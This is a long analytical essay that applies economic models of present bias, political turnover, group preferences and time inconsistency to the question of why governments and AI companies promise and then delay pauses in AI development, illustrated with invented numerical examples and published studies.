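The cost of a pause will probably rise above 10. As hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on new AI models, stopping the flow of better ones disrupts more of the economy. Rising costs give a planner with a β of 1 another reason to pause early, but a naive planner can see them rising and still wait.

The best-known example, from O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 article, involves a person who must miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. A naive person with a β of 0.5 puts it off until the last Saturday and misses the best film. Sarver gives the general rule that, if the benefit is constant, a naive person waits whenever the loss from acting next period is less than 1/β times the loss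 from acting now. With a β of 0.7, the loss can rise by up to 43 per cent per period and the person will still wait.

Suppose the cost of pausing starts at 10 and rises by 20 per cent at each threshold, and each missed threshold still adds a loss of 1. At the first threshold, waiting seems to cost 0.7 × (12 + 1) = 9.1, which is less than 10, so the planner waits. By the fifth threshold the pause costs 20.7, and the planner is still waiting. If it had expected the cost to rise by half at the second threshold, to 15, it would have paused immediately.

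Rising costs can also make the planner unwilling to pause later, even if it would have paused early. If each missed threshold adds a loss of 3 instead of 1, the planner pauses at the first threshold, because waiting seems to cost 10.5, more than pausing does. It would also pause at the second. But if an unrelated problem, such as a budget crisis, prevents it from pausing at either, then by the third threshold pausing costs 14.4 and waiting seems to cost only 14.2. From then on the planner waits every time. Eventually the pause may cost more than all the losses it could still prevent. Refusing it is then no longer procrastination, because a planner with no present bias would refuse it too.

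The person with the report does finish it, because the 1999 model requires everyone to do the task by a last date. Nothing comparable forces a government to pause. *Choice and Procrastination* shows that without a last date, the harm from delay has no limit. Hyndman and Bisin (2021) found that naive people without a deadline never complete a task, even when the effort it requires varies randomly over time. A last date is also weaker if the planner may still refuse to act on it, because the planner then faces the single-threshold choice and may reject the pause for good.

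Real planners could also learn. After putting off a task enough times, a person may realise that they won't do it next time either, and so do it today. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge this and regard endless delay as an artefact of their simple model. But they suspect that people learn slowly and do not carry the lesson from one task to another. In the 1999 article they note that people can know they are always too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

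### When the next threshold looks dangerous

The condition for endless delay also limits what present bias can explain. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, a hundred times the loss from the pause, and pausing would remove the chance of a catastrophe at the next threshold. The expected loss from waiting is then 1,000 times that chance.

| β | A naive planner never pauses if each missed threshold costs less than | Equivalent chance of a catastrophe costing 1,000 |
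|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 0.7 | 4.29 | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1% |

With a β of 0.7, a planner who puts the chance above 0.43 per cent pauses immediately, naive or not. A planner who put it at 5 per cent would face an expected loss of 50 and would wait only if its β were below about 0.17, far lower than any of the estimates in the first section. Mild present bias can therefore explain why people who think each further step slightly risky defer a pause, but not why someone would defer it who thinks the next threshold very dangerous and thinks a pause would remove the danger.

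The case for pausing depends on how much danger the planner's own pause would remove, which can be much less than the danger it sees. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, rejected a pause despite fearing that AI agents might soon take over the internet, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If rivals would carry on and create the same danger, stopping alone prevents little of the loss, so even a planner with no present bias might refuse to pause.

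The limit also depends on how long the planner expects to wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that period length can matter a great deal in models of present bias, because what looks like one monthly decision may be thirty daily ones. Suppose that thresholds are two years apart, that the expected loss of 50 builds up evenly between them, and that officials could start the pause in any week. Each week's delay then adds about 0.48 to the expected loss, far below the limit of 4.29, so a naive planner could put off even this pause week after week. This holds only if the whole burden of 10 falls in the first week, perhaps as a political row on the day of the announcement. If only 1 of the 10 falls in that week and the rest is spread over the following months, the limit drops to about 0.43, which is less than the 0.48 added by a week's delay, and the planner pauses at once. If the danger comes all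 at once, for instance from releasing a model whose weights nobody can recall, the planner cannot divide it into small weekly losses, and the original limit of 4.29 applies.

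## The sophisticated planner: what foresight changes without a binding rule

A planner who knows about its own present bias cannot count on pausing at the next threshold. It has to predict what it will do there and choose now with that prediction in mind. This foresight prevents endless delay when the planner is tempted to put off a cost, even though nothing binds its later decisions. But it can also make the planner give in sooner when the temptation is to take a benefit too early.

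### A game between successive decision-makers

Economists treat a present-biased planner's successive selves as players in a game, because the selves disagree about which of them should bear a cost. They usually solve the game by backward induction, starting with the last player, whose choice depends on nobody else's. The player before can predict that choice and respond to it, and so on back to the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin require each player to choose what is best by its current preferences, given what it expects later players to do. A naive planner meets this requirement too, but its expectations are wrong.

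Their example of the four Saturday films also works for AI pauses. Suppose a government must pause at one of four thresholds, and pausing has the same costs as missing the films, which are 3, 5, 8 and 13 in order. The benefit is the same whenever the pause happens. A planner without present bias again pauses at the first threshold. With a β of 1/2, the comparisons are as follows.

| Threshold | Cost of pausing now | Cost of waiting, as the naive planner sees it | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated planner sees it |
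|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (pause at 2) | 2.5 (pause at 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (pause at 3) | 6.5 (pause at 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (pause at 4) | 6.5 (pause at 4) |
| 4 | 13 | must pause | must pause |

The two planners choose differently only at the second threshold. The naive planner waits there because it expects to pause at the third, at a cost it now discounts to 4. The sophisticated planner knows that it would wait again at the third threshold and pause only at the fourth, at a cost of 13. It discounts that cost to 6.5, so it pauses at the second threshold for 5. It waits at the first threshold because it correctly predicts that it will pause at the second. The naive planner keeps waiting until the fourth threshold, where it pauses at a cost of 13.

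A real government might refuse to pause even at the last threshold. Cerrone and Lades (2017) proved in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* that in this kind of one-task model, a sophisticated person still acts no later than a naive one with the same preferences. In the example, suppose the benefit of pausing is 20, which the planner values at 10 on the day of the pause. The planner would then refuse to pause at the fourth threshold, where the cost is 13. A sophisticated planner foresees this, so it would pause at the third threshold rather than never. At the second, it would leave the pause to the third. At the first, the choice is therefore between pausing now at a cost of 3 and pausing at the third threshold at a cost of 8, which feels like 4 in advance. The sophisticated planner pauses immediately, whereas the naive planner never pauses.

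Extending a deadline can also have opposite effects on the two planners. If the government had to pause by the second threshold, both planners would wait until then. If the deadline moved to the third, the naive planner would wait until the third, but the sophisticated planner would pause at the first because it could no longer trust itself to pause at the second. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) gives the similar case of a student who finishes an assignment earlier when the professor extends the deadline. Freeman proves that an extra opportunity that a person does not use can make a sophisticated person act earlier but not later, and a naive person later but not earlier.

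Foresight can also make a planner act too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, while the effort of writing it is valued at 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is the best day by the long-run standard. A sophisticated person with a β of 1/2 writes it on Friday, knowing that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday. A government that expected to put off a later pause might likewise pause before researchers had models worth studying, which was Amodei's objection to pausing in 2023.

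### How much delay a sophisticated planner tolerates

The repeated example from the previous section, with a pause cost of 10, a loss of 1 per missed threshold and a β of 0.7, has no last threshold. The naive planner never pauses in it, but the sophisticated planner considers how long the wait will really last. A delay of d thresholds seems to cost

0.7 × (10 + d) = 7 + 0.7d

The planner prefers delaying to pausing now as long as the loss from delay seems to be below 10. The planner will tolerate a delay of four thresholds, which seems to carry a loss of 9.8, but not a delay of five, which seems to carry one of 10.5.

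Suppose the planner expects to pause at the fifth threshold and, if it failed to, at the tenth, the fifteenth and so on. At the first threshold it faces a delay of four, so it waits, and it waits at the next three because the remaining delay is even shorter. At the fifth, the next expected pause is five thresholds away, so it pauses now. The planner does what it expected to do, which makes the plan an equilibrium. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in *Choice and Procrastination* that a sophisticated person's plans follow this kind of cycle in general, with planned actions one period further apart than the longest delay the person would tolerate.

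The sophisticated planner therefore loses at most 4 by delaying. The previous section's limit of about 4.29 applied to the naive planner's loss from each missed threshold, but here it applies to the loss from the entire delay.

### Why the model cannot say which threshold

The same reasoning supports a plan to pause at the first, sixth and eleventh thresholds, or at the second, seventh and twelfth. There are five such cycles, so the pause may come immediately or after up to four delays. Each cycle is consistent with the planner's preferences and correct expectations. The model has no last threshold to reason back from, so it gives no grounds for choosing among them.

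A known last threshold would determine when the planner first pauses, but the date would depend on exactly where that threshold was. If the planner would certainly pause at the last of 20 thresholds, counting back in fives puts the first planned pause at the fifth. With 21 thresholds, it falls at the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that one extra period can change the date of action even when there are more than a thousand periods. Nobody knows how many capability thresholds lie ahead, so counting back from the last one is a poor way to predict when a government will pause.

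They also describe a plan that leaves the decision partly to chance, although they exclude such plans from their main analysis. In the pause example, the planner would pause with a probability of about 23 per cent at each threshold. The expected delay from waiting would then be about 4.29 thresholds, which would leave the planner indifferent between waiting and pausing now. An outsider who saw several deferrals followed by a pause could not tell this plan from one of the fixed cycles.

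The cycles also depend on expectations that stay the same from one date to the next. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule out a person who waits today because they expect to act tomorrow, then waits tomorrow because they now expect to act the day after. This condition is reasonable for one person who predicts their own behaviour correctly, but it is more demanding for successive governments, which would all have to agree on whose turn it was to pause. If each government thought it was the next one's turn, there might be no pause even if they all understood present bias perfectly.

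Models of saving have a similar problem. Laibson and Maxted (2022), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, solved one model of a sophisticated consumer with periods of different lengths. With annual periods and a β of 0.5, an extra penny could make the consumer cut a year's spending by roughly 40 per cent, because spending less now can influence what later selves do. With periods of two weeks or less, these jumps disappeared and the predictions barely changed with period length. Shortening the periods only works if there are random shocks in every period, which make later selves harder to manipulate. Laibson and Maxted also warn that such short periods may not suit models of time-inconsistent governments, so this solution may not help with a decision that ministers face only every year or two.

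The limit on total delay is less fragile than the date of the pause. If the planner in the example could decide twice as often, and each missed chance caused a loss of 0.5, it would tolerate eight delays instead of four, but the greatest possible loss would still be 4. If it could decide ten times as often, the greatest possible loss would be 4.2. The model therefore gives a usable estimate of how much harm a sophisticated planner will accept before pausing, as long as the whole cost of 10 still falls at the moment of the decision.

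### When foresight makes restraint collapse

Releasing a powerful model has the opposite timing from a pause, because the developer gets revenue and prestige at once and any harm comes later. With this timing, present bias leads people to act too soon, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call preproperation. They illustrate it with the same four films, but now the person has a coupon for one of them. A person without present bias waits for the best film, worth 13. With a β of 1/2, a naive person sees the third, worth 8, and a sophisticated person sees the first, worth 3.

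The following numbers, again invented, apply this to a model release. Releasing the model brings an immediate reward of 10 at any of four thresholds. The delayed harm is 12 at the first threshold, and safety testing reduces it by 4 before each later one. With a β of 0.7, the planner sees these values:

| Threshold | Delayed harm | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting, naive | Value of waiting, sophisticated |
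|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.6 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | none | none |

The naive planner waits twice because it expects to hold out until the fourth threshold, where the release is worth 10 and does no harm, but it gives in at the third. The sophisticated planner predicts that it would give in at the third, so it expects waiting at the second to lead only to a release worth 6. Discounted by beta, that is 4.2, less than the 4.4 from releasing immediately. It would therefore release at the second threshold, and by the same reasoning it releases at the first. Expecting to release at one threshold leads it to release at the one before, which O'Donoghue and Rabin compare to the way cooperation unravels when two players know how many rounds of a game remain.

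By the long-run standard, the naive planner's release is worth 6 and the sophisticated planner's is worth −2, so the sophisticated planner would have done better never to release the model. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that, with immediate rewards, even a very slight bias can cause severe losses for sophisticated people, while the possible loss for naive people shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. This reverses their result for immediate costs. The naive planner still mispredicts its own behavior, but that mistake gives it a reason to wait.

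O'Donoghue and Rabin mention some reasons to doubt that restraint always collapses so completely. Players in a repeated game who are slightly uncertain about one another may cooperate for most of it, and uncertainty about later selves might similarly encourage waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that this argument has some merit, but note that each self acts only once. Today's self would have to treat yesterday's restraint as evidence of what tomorrow's self will do. That inference is even weaker when an election has put different people in charge.

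The result can also change when the planner faces the temptation more than once. In one of their examples, a person with a β of 1/2 can take rewards of 6, 11 and 21 on successive dates, at most one per date. If the person may take only one, they take the 6. If they must take two, they wait and take the 11 and the 21, because waiting forces the next self to take one reward on each remaining date. A limit on how often a developer could release models might therefore help it hold back, even if the limit didn't specify when to start.

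### Expecting the next government to give way

A government deciding whether to keep a slowdown faces the same problem if it expects its successor to end the slowdown. The four thresholds in the release example can represent four terms of office. The first government would leave the model unreleased if later governments did the same until testing had removed the danger. But it expects the second to allow the release, so it allows the release itself and takes the reward.

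*The Conservation Multiplier* (Harstad, 2022) finds the same domino effect in a model of governments deciding how much rainforest to clear. Each government gains more from clearing land while it is in office than from a rival clearing it later. If it expects future governments to clear too much, it has less reason to conserve, so it clears more itself. In a rough calibration for Brazil, Harstad estimates that these expectations make the total effect of a change in incentives about 3.2 times its direct effect. The comparison with AI is closest for decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

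A government may also decline to start a slowdown because it expects its successor to abandon it. Suppose the current government must bear a cost of 1 for preparations, its successor must bear a cost of 10, and the benefit of 13 comes after that. In the long-run view, the slowdown has a net benefit of 2. But the successor will value the benefit at 9.1 and refuse to bear the cost of 10. A naive government bears the cost of 1 and gets nothing. A sophisticated government doesn't start, which wastes less but makes it look indifferent to the danger.

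Confidence that later governments will act is a reason to wait when a single government could complete the whole pause, as in the earlier case, but a reason to do one's share when every government must maintain a slowdown. Karp and Tsur (2008) studied the second kind of restraint in *Time perspective and climate change policy*. In their model, successive policymakers discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and each chooses between stabilising greenhouse gases and carrying on as usual while the risk of catastrophe grows. At some costs of stabilisation, permanent stabilisation and permanent business as usual are both equilibria, because stabilising is worth more to a policymaker who expects later ones to continue it. In other equilibria, stabilisation starts late. Two governments with the same preferences and evidence could therefore behave differently because only one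 trusted its successors.

In the record from 2023 to 2026, ministers and executives who put off restrictions cited foreign rivals, missing standards and unclear measurements. They did not say that their successors would drop the restrictions anyway. Politicians might be reluctant to give that reason in public, but without evidence that they believed this, the domino effect is only a possible explanation for the delays.

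### An experiment in which the aware acted later

Cerrone and Lades tested the prediction that sophisticated people finish unpleasant tasks no later than naive ones. In 2015 they recruited 162 students at Royal Holloway to put letters into envelopes on one of three consecutive Tuesdays. The job grew from 20 letters on the first date to 35 on the second and 60 on the third. Everyone who did it received £8 one week after the last date, so waiting meant more work for the same pay.

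To measure present bias, they had participants divide money between earlier and later payments. They classed present-biased participants as sophisticated if they had described themselves as people who delay things, and the rest as naive. Of the 125 students with usable data, 31 were sophisticated and 18 were naive. On the first Tuesday, 72.2 per cent of the naive group did the job, compared with 38.7 per cent of the sophisticated group. If failure to do the job counts as a fourth date, the average date was 1.44 for the naive group and 2.07 for the sophisticated group, a significant difference in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

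Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit may explain the result. People who have often procrastinated know that they do it, and may also find it harder to stop. Among the sophisticated participants, 97 per cent reported having recently delayed something they should have done earlier, compared with 56 per cent of the naive ones. The sophisticated group also had a stronger estimated bias, with an average β of 0.65 against 0.75. The theory compares people with the same bias who differ only in whether they foresee it, but these two groups also differed in the strength of their bias.

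Other features of the results make them weak evidence against the theory. Half of the participants with no measurable present bias also skipped the first date, although the theory predicts that all of them would do the job then. Other commitments or the trip to campus may have mattered as much as the letters. The difference between naive and sophisticated participants also disappeared when Cerrone and Lades classified people by their reports of past procrastination instead of their choices about money. Cerrone (2026), with Lades and others, later showed that assuming people are equally aware of their bias over money and over effort can distort the estimates.

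The experiment is consistent with the backward induction, but it gives reason to doubt that awareness is a sign that someone will act sooner. People may know about their bias because it is strong and they have often acted on it. By the same logic, a government that openly admits to putting off hard decisions may be more likely than others to put off the next one.

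## How elections and turnover make a government act as if present-biased

The estimates of β so far come from people, such as thirsty volunteers and students with envelopes to fill. A government can act as if present-biased without cravings or dread of its own, because β only describes how a decision-maker weighs different dates, whatever the reason for the weights. If a party's interests lead it to count a cost more heavily today than at a later date, it can make and break plans as a dieter does, even if every minister is perfectly patient. Bergmann and Moretti note in *Trading budget deficits for public investment* that governments behave as if they were present-biased in rival political explanations of government debt.

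### What a dollar is worth in office

Losing elections can be enough to produce a β below 1, as Harstad and Kessler (2024) show with a model of environmental policy in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*. The party in power decides how to spend the money left after paying for environmental protection, so it values each remaining dollar more than a party out of power does. They call this extra value Δ (unrelated to the discount factor δ). It is large when the parties want to spend money on very different things, and they say it can also be read as a measure of corruption.

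Write b for the weight that a party puts on the cost of acting while it is in office, and p for its chance of being in power at any later date. A cost that falls today has the full weight b. At a later date, the party will still be in office with probability p and give the cost a weight of b. With probability 1 − p it will be out of office and give the cost a weight of only b − Δ. The expected weight of a later cost is therefore

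pb + (1 − p)(b − Δ) = b − (1 − p)Δ

Dividing this by the weight of a cost today gives the formula in Harstad and Kessler's Lemma 1:

β = (b − (1 − p)Δ)/b

The party cares equally about pollution whether or not it is in office, so turnover reduces the weight of future costs but not of future benefits. Harstad and Kessler convert this to the usual beta-delta form by dividing the harm from pollution by β and then multiplying everything in the future by β. This rescaling doesn't change the party's choices.

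Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, derives the same result as Lemma 1 in slightly different units, with b equal to 1 + Δ. A dollar is worth 1 to a party out of office and 1 + Δ to a party in office, so β is (1 + pΔ)/(1 + Δ). If Δ is zero, or if the party is certain to stay in power (p = 1), β is 1. When β is below 1, Harstad writes, the party in office sees sustainability as "a great idea to pursue", but for the next government.

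Suppose the governing party has an even chance of holding power later, so p is 0.5, and Δ is 0.6 of b. Then β is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, the value used in the pause example. The 0.6 is invented, and it is a strong assumption because it means a dollar is worth two and a half times as much to a party in office as to one in opposition. If a dollar were worth only a quarter more in office, β would be 0.9.

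With these numbers, a pause costs the party 10 in office but 4 in opposition, because the lost revenue would then have paid for its rivals' plans. The benefit is worth 8.4 to the party either way. Before the election, the expected cost of a later pause is 7, so the party values the pause at +1.4. If it wins and the threshold is reached, the cost is 10 and the value is −1.6. These values match those in the original example, where the formula multiplied a benefit of 12 by 0.7 to get 8.4.

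In the version published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Harstad and Kessler (2025) again find that the effect is strongest where politics is unstable and polarised. In their paper, the effect works through the number of countries that sign a treaty.

### Would a secure government pause?

In Harstad and Kessler's model, a party certain to stay in power would not promise a pause in the first place. It expects to bear the full cost of 10 for a benefit of 8.4, so it opposes the pause in advance as well as on the day. In the example, the party favours a later pause only if its chance of holding power is below about 73 per cent. Turnover changes what the party wants from later governments, but its decision on the day depends only on the costs and benefits to a party in office.

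Furusawa and Lai reach the opposite conclusion in *A Theory of Government Procrastination* (2013), using a slightly different assumption. In their model, a party gives full weight to society's costs and benefits while in office and a lower weight, α, while out of office. It might care less in opposition because it can't use the resulting prosperity or goodwill to carry out its own policies. If p is 0.5 and α is 0.4, future benefits and costs both get a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the party reverses its decision on the pause exactly as before. But a party certain to stay in office would value the benefit at the full 12 and pause immediately.

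Which model fits an AI pause better depends on why the party wants one. If ministers fear a catastrophe that would harm them and their families, they benefit from a pause whether or not they hold office, as in Harstad and Kessler's model. If they mainly want credit for a safe and prosperous term, Furusawa and Lai's model is closer. Evidence that secure governments keep their promises more often would therefore support one version of the turnover account and count against the other.

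Both models give a simple β only if winning one election does not help a party win the next. Furusawa and Lai show that an incumbency advantage spreads the drop in weights over several terms. The party still favours later action over immediate action, but the distinction between "now" and "later" is less sharp. For example, if each party has a 70 per cent chance of re-election and α is 0.4, the weights on the next three terms are about 0.82, 0.75 and 0.72 before ordinary discounting, and later weights fall towards 0.7.

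### From budget deficits to procrastination

Economists first used turnover to explain why governments borrow. In *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (1989), Persson and Svensson describe a government that expects a freer-spending successor and borrows to leave that successor less to spend. In Alesina and Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (1990), two parties want different public goods, and the incumbent borrows to buy the ones it prefers, knowing that the other party may have to repay the debt by cutting its own programmes.

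Furusawa and Lai credit Manuel Amador's 2003 work on sovereign debt with showing that alternation in power makes the ruling party itself present-biased. Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2016) also analysed rotation in office, in a paper on "quasi-geometric" discounting, another name for beta-delta discounting. These models concern public finance, so applying them to AI is an analogy.

Furusawa and Lai apply the idea to a single project with an immediate cost and lasting benefits, such as a flood barrier. Two parties alternate in office, and each would like the other to pay. Suppose the project yields 1 per term forever, δ is 0.9, and the parties are evenly matched and place no value on benefits while in opposition. Society gains from the project if it costs less than 10. Their formulas imply that whichever party is in office builds it immediately if it costs less than about 1.8, and that neither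 party ever builds it if it costs more than 5.5. Between those costs, each party would build it if it thought the other never would, but would wait if it thought the other was about to. The project may then be built only if one particular party wins, or both parties may leave the decision partly to chance.

A party that dominates elections has more reason to pay for an expensive project because it expects to be in office to enjoy the results, while the weaker party has less reason to pay even for a cheap one. Furusawa and Lai mention China's high-speed railways as an example of a dominant party's investment. The network grew from 649 kilometres in 2008 to nearly 8,400 a few years later, though one country's railways are weak evidence.

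The parties in these models know that elections are coming and correctly predict each other's choices. They are therefore sophisticated planners, and turnover does not produce the naive planner's endless delay. In Furusawa and Lai's model, a governing party can put off a pause indefinitely, but only because both parties know that the cost is too high for either of them.

### When patient and impatient people decide together

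A group can also become present-biased when its members have different discount rates, even if each member's preferences are consistent over time. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of two people, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who choose whatever maximises their combined satisfaction. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they take the 10, because it gives a combined 20 and waiting gives 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options move one day later, the 10 gives 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 gives 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. The impatient person hardly cares about distant dates, so the patient person has more influence over choices about those dates.

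In a hypothetical cabinet of ten, three ministers care only about the present and seven do not discount the future at all. If the cabinet averages their valuations, it gives the present a weight of 1 and every later period a weight of 0.7, which is beta-delta discounting with β at 0.7. One period before the threshold, the three impatient ministers are indifferent to a pause and the other seven want it, so the cabinet favors it. At the threshold, the three each feel the whole cost of 10 and see no benefit. Their total loss of 30 outweighs the other seven's total gain of 14, so the cabinet opposes the pause.

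Gollier and Zeckhauser showed in 2005 that a representative of people with different time preferences could have a discount rate that varies over time. Jackson and Yariv later extended the problem from particular ways of pooling preferences to all of them. They proved that if members have different discount factors, any collective utility function that is time-consistent and respects unanimous preferences must follow a single member's preferences.

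The result assumes that the group combines its members' preferences in the same way at every date. The two people in the example would not reverse their choice if they agreed today on how much say each would have tomorrow and kept to the agreement. But the agreement would give the impatient person less say tomorrow than today, so that person would have good reason to reopen it when tomorrow came.

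The outcome also depends on the decision rule. If the ten ministers voted, the pause would win by seven to three on the day. Jackson and Yariv found that when there are more than two options, a majority may prefer a second plan to the first, a third to the second, and the first to the third. The outcome could then depend on the order of the votes. A cabinet choosing only between pausing and not pausing avoids this problem, unless its most strongly opposed members can block a majority.

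In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), sixty participants acted as planners, each choosing between sets of payoffs for a group of three. Their choices determined other participants' pay. In one question, the earlier option gave the three members 105, 105 and 80, and the later option gave them 32, 144 and 80. A second question delayed both options by one period, and the payoffs became 21, 95 and 80 for the earlier option and 6, 130 and 80 for the later one. More than a third of the planners chose the earlier option in the first question and the later option in the second. Across all such questions, three quarters of the planners were present-biased, and only one was time-consistent.

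No one in the experiment had to wait for anything, because the payoffs already included the discounting. A planner who wanted the largest total would choose 290 over 256 in the first question and 216 over 196 in the second. This pair of choices counts as present bias. The experiment therefore shows that people who balance the interests of patient and impatient members will often reverse their choices without being tempted themselves, but it doesn't show that real committees decide this way.

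### Evidence from voters and officials

Governments may also act present-biased because the people who elect them are. *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) models voters who tie up their savings to keep themselves from overspending, then support politicians who undo this precaution by borrowing to give them money now. A government that followed such voters on AI would favour a pause while it was still in the future, then abandon it once voters felt its drawbacks.

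In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing in advance, even though each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 or so of future damage. A party that pauses AI development to prevent an accident could face the same problem, since voters would see the drawbacks of the pause but not the accident it prevented.

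These results do not establish that voters are present-biased, because voters may not notice preparation or may find it hard to tell whether it worked. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research from 2022 by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that voters are more interested in preparation than legislators believe. Both findings could be correct, because people may support a precaution when asked about it and still not vote for the party that paid for it.

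Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, measured present bias directly in a field experiment with public workers in Pakistan. They asked 425 female community health workers to divide household visits, a normal part of their job, between two dates a week apart. The workers chose a week before the first date and again on that date, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. When choosing on the first date, individuals assigned it about 9 per cent fewer visits than they had a week earlier, and pairs assigned it about 13 per cent fewer.

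The more biased member of a pair had the most influence on the pair's bias. Differences in the two members' discount rates and bargaining power also mattered, as the theory of pooled preferences predicts. Earlier studies had found groups less biased than individuals, but Chaudhry and Hussain point out that those studies used choices about money and groups that had formed on their own, such as married couples. Their pairs had no leader, staff or written procedures, so a ministry might do better. Still, the experiment suggests that having more than one person make a decision does not by itself make the decision more consistent.

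Behaviour alone may not show which of these causes is at work. Tsukahara's *Present bias and endogenous fiscal deficits* found that, under certain conditions, a budget contest between two present-biased policymakers has the same outcome as one between two policymakers without present bias.

### Short horizons and hidden costs

People also call governments short-termist when they care only about their time in office, or when they time policies so that voters feel the burden only after an election. Neither has the same effect as the β that turnover produces.

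A government with a short horizon gives little weight to anything that happens after it leaves. If the next threshold is beyond its horizon, it cares about neither the cost nor the benefit of a pause there and would give up nothing to secure one. Furusawa and Lai stress that a merely myopic government, like the impatient planner, never wants a later government to carry out a policy it refuses to carry out itself. In the turnover example, by contrast, the party values the later pause at +1.4 and would accept a small cost now to secure it.

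Harstad describes how a government can improve its chances of re-election with a policy whose benefits come first, if voters notice the long-term costs only after the vote. A pause's costs come before its benefits, so a government worried about the next election would postpone it until afterwards. The government might then carry out the pause, since it would no longer have that reason to wait. Observers could not tell from the delay alone whether the government sincerely supported a later pause or was only pretending to.

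Of these explanations, only turnover predicts that a party will sincerely support a later pause and then refuse it if in office when the pause is due. Private papers showing that ministers tried to secure a pause starting after the next election would be better evidence for this explanation than a public promise.

### Thresholds that arrive before the next election

Furusawa and Lai treat each period as a full term of office, but AI thresholds may arrive much faster than elections. If a party promises a pause for next year and no election is due before then, its chance of still being in power is close to 1, and so is the β that turnover produces. Neither model then produces a reversal, because the party would want the pause at neither date in Harstad and Kessler's model and at both dates in Furusawa and Lai's.

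Suppose elections come every four years, the governing party wins half of them, and a new threshold arrives every year. At a randomly chosen moment, there is a one in four chance that an election will come before the next threshold, so the governing party has an 87.5 per cent chance of being in power when that threshold arrives. This makes β 0.925 instead of 0.7, which is too high for a reversal in either version of the pause example. But 0.925 is an average. Shortly before an election, β for a threshold just after it is still 0.7, so if turnover is the cause, sincere promises should mostly concern the period after the next vote.

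Elections and turnover do not explain the British delay well. Starmer's government delayed its own AI bill while the same party was in power and no general election was due. They do not explain Anthropic's change of policy any better, because companies don't hold elections and Amodei led the company throughout.

Individual ministers can lose their jobs much sooner than their party loses power, as when Burnham replaced Starmer. If a minister had a 30 per cent chance of leaving office within a year, and being in office raised the value of a dollar as much for the minister as for the party in the example, β would be 0.82, just low enough for a reversal. But a minister who leaves while the party stays in power still sees the money go to policies the party supports, so the extra value of being in office should be smaller and β closer to 1.

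Pooled preferences and officials' own bias do not depend on elections, so they could still cause reversals at thresholds only months apart. The health workers in Pakistan changed their plans within a week.

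## When a promise to slow AI fails without any present bias

A government can break a promise to slow AI even if it still weighs the consequences exactly as it did when it made the promise. Companies invest according to whether they expect the government to keep its promise, and their investments can then make the promise too expensive to keep. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that such cases are common in economic policy, and their reasoning later became a standard argument for independent central banks.

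Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on a fixed goal and that policymakers know what their actions will do. They call a policy consistent if the choice at each date is the best one, given what people have already done. Even under these assumptions, they found that a consistent policy generally leaves society worse off than a plan the government had to keep.

### Houses on a flood plain

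Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, dams and levees to protect them are worth the expense. If people knew that the government would never build the dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But each builder knows that if enough others build too, the government will protect them all. So unless a law forbids it, people build on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

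The government makes no error at any stage, since the levees are worth building once the houses are there. Kydland and Prescott say that the bad result is "not due to myopia". A policy affects society directly, and it also affects what people do beforehand because they anticipate it. The best plan takes both effects into account. By the time the government acts, people have already made their earlier decisions, so it considers only the direct effect. Its choice matches the best plan only if those earlier decisions do not depend on the policy people expect, or if they make no difference to society.

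Economists have since estimated the size of the problem in real places. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) simulates levee building under the American Flood Control Act of 1936 and finds that policymakers who cannot commit to long-term plans tend to build too much. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) models the Indonesian government's proposed sea wall for its sinking capital. In the model, the prospect of protection keeps developers and residents near the coast, even in the long run.

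### Announce, invest, enforce

The following game applies the argument to AI, using invented numbers. The pause still brings a loss of 10 and a benefit of 12, but β and δ are both 1, so the government is neither present-biased nor impatient.

1. The government announces that it will halt all training above a capability threshold.
2. Companies decide whether to spend 5 on data centres for models above the threshold.
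3. The government decides whether to enforce the halt. If it does not, the companies earn 15 from the new models, and everyone else bears an expected harm of 12.

| Outcome | Companies | Everyone else | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies build, government halts training | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Companies build, government allows training | +10 | −12 | −2 |

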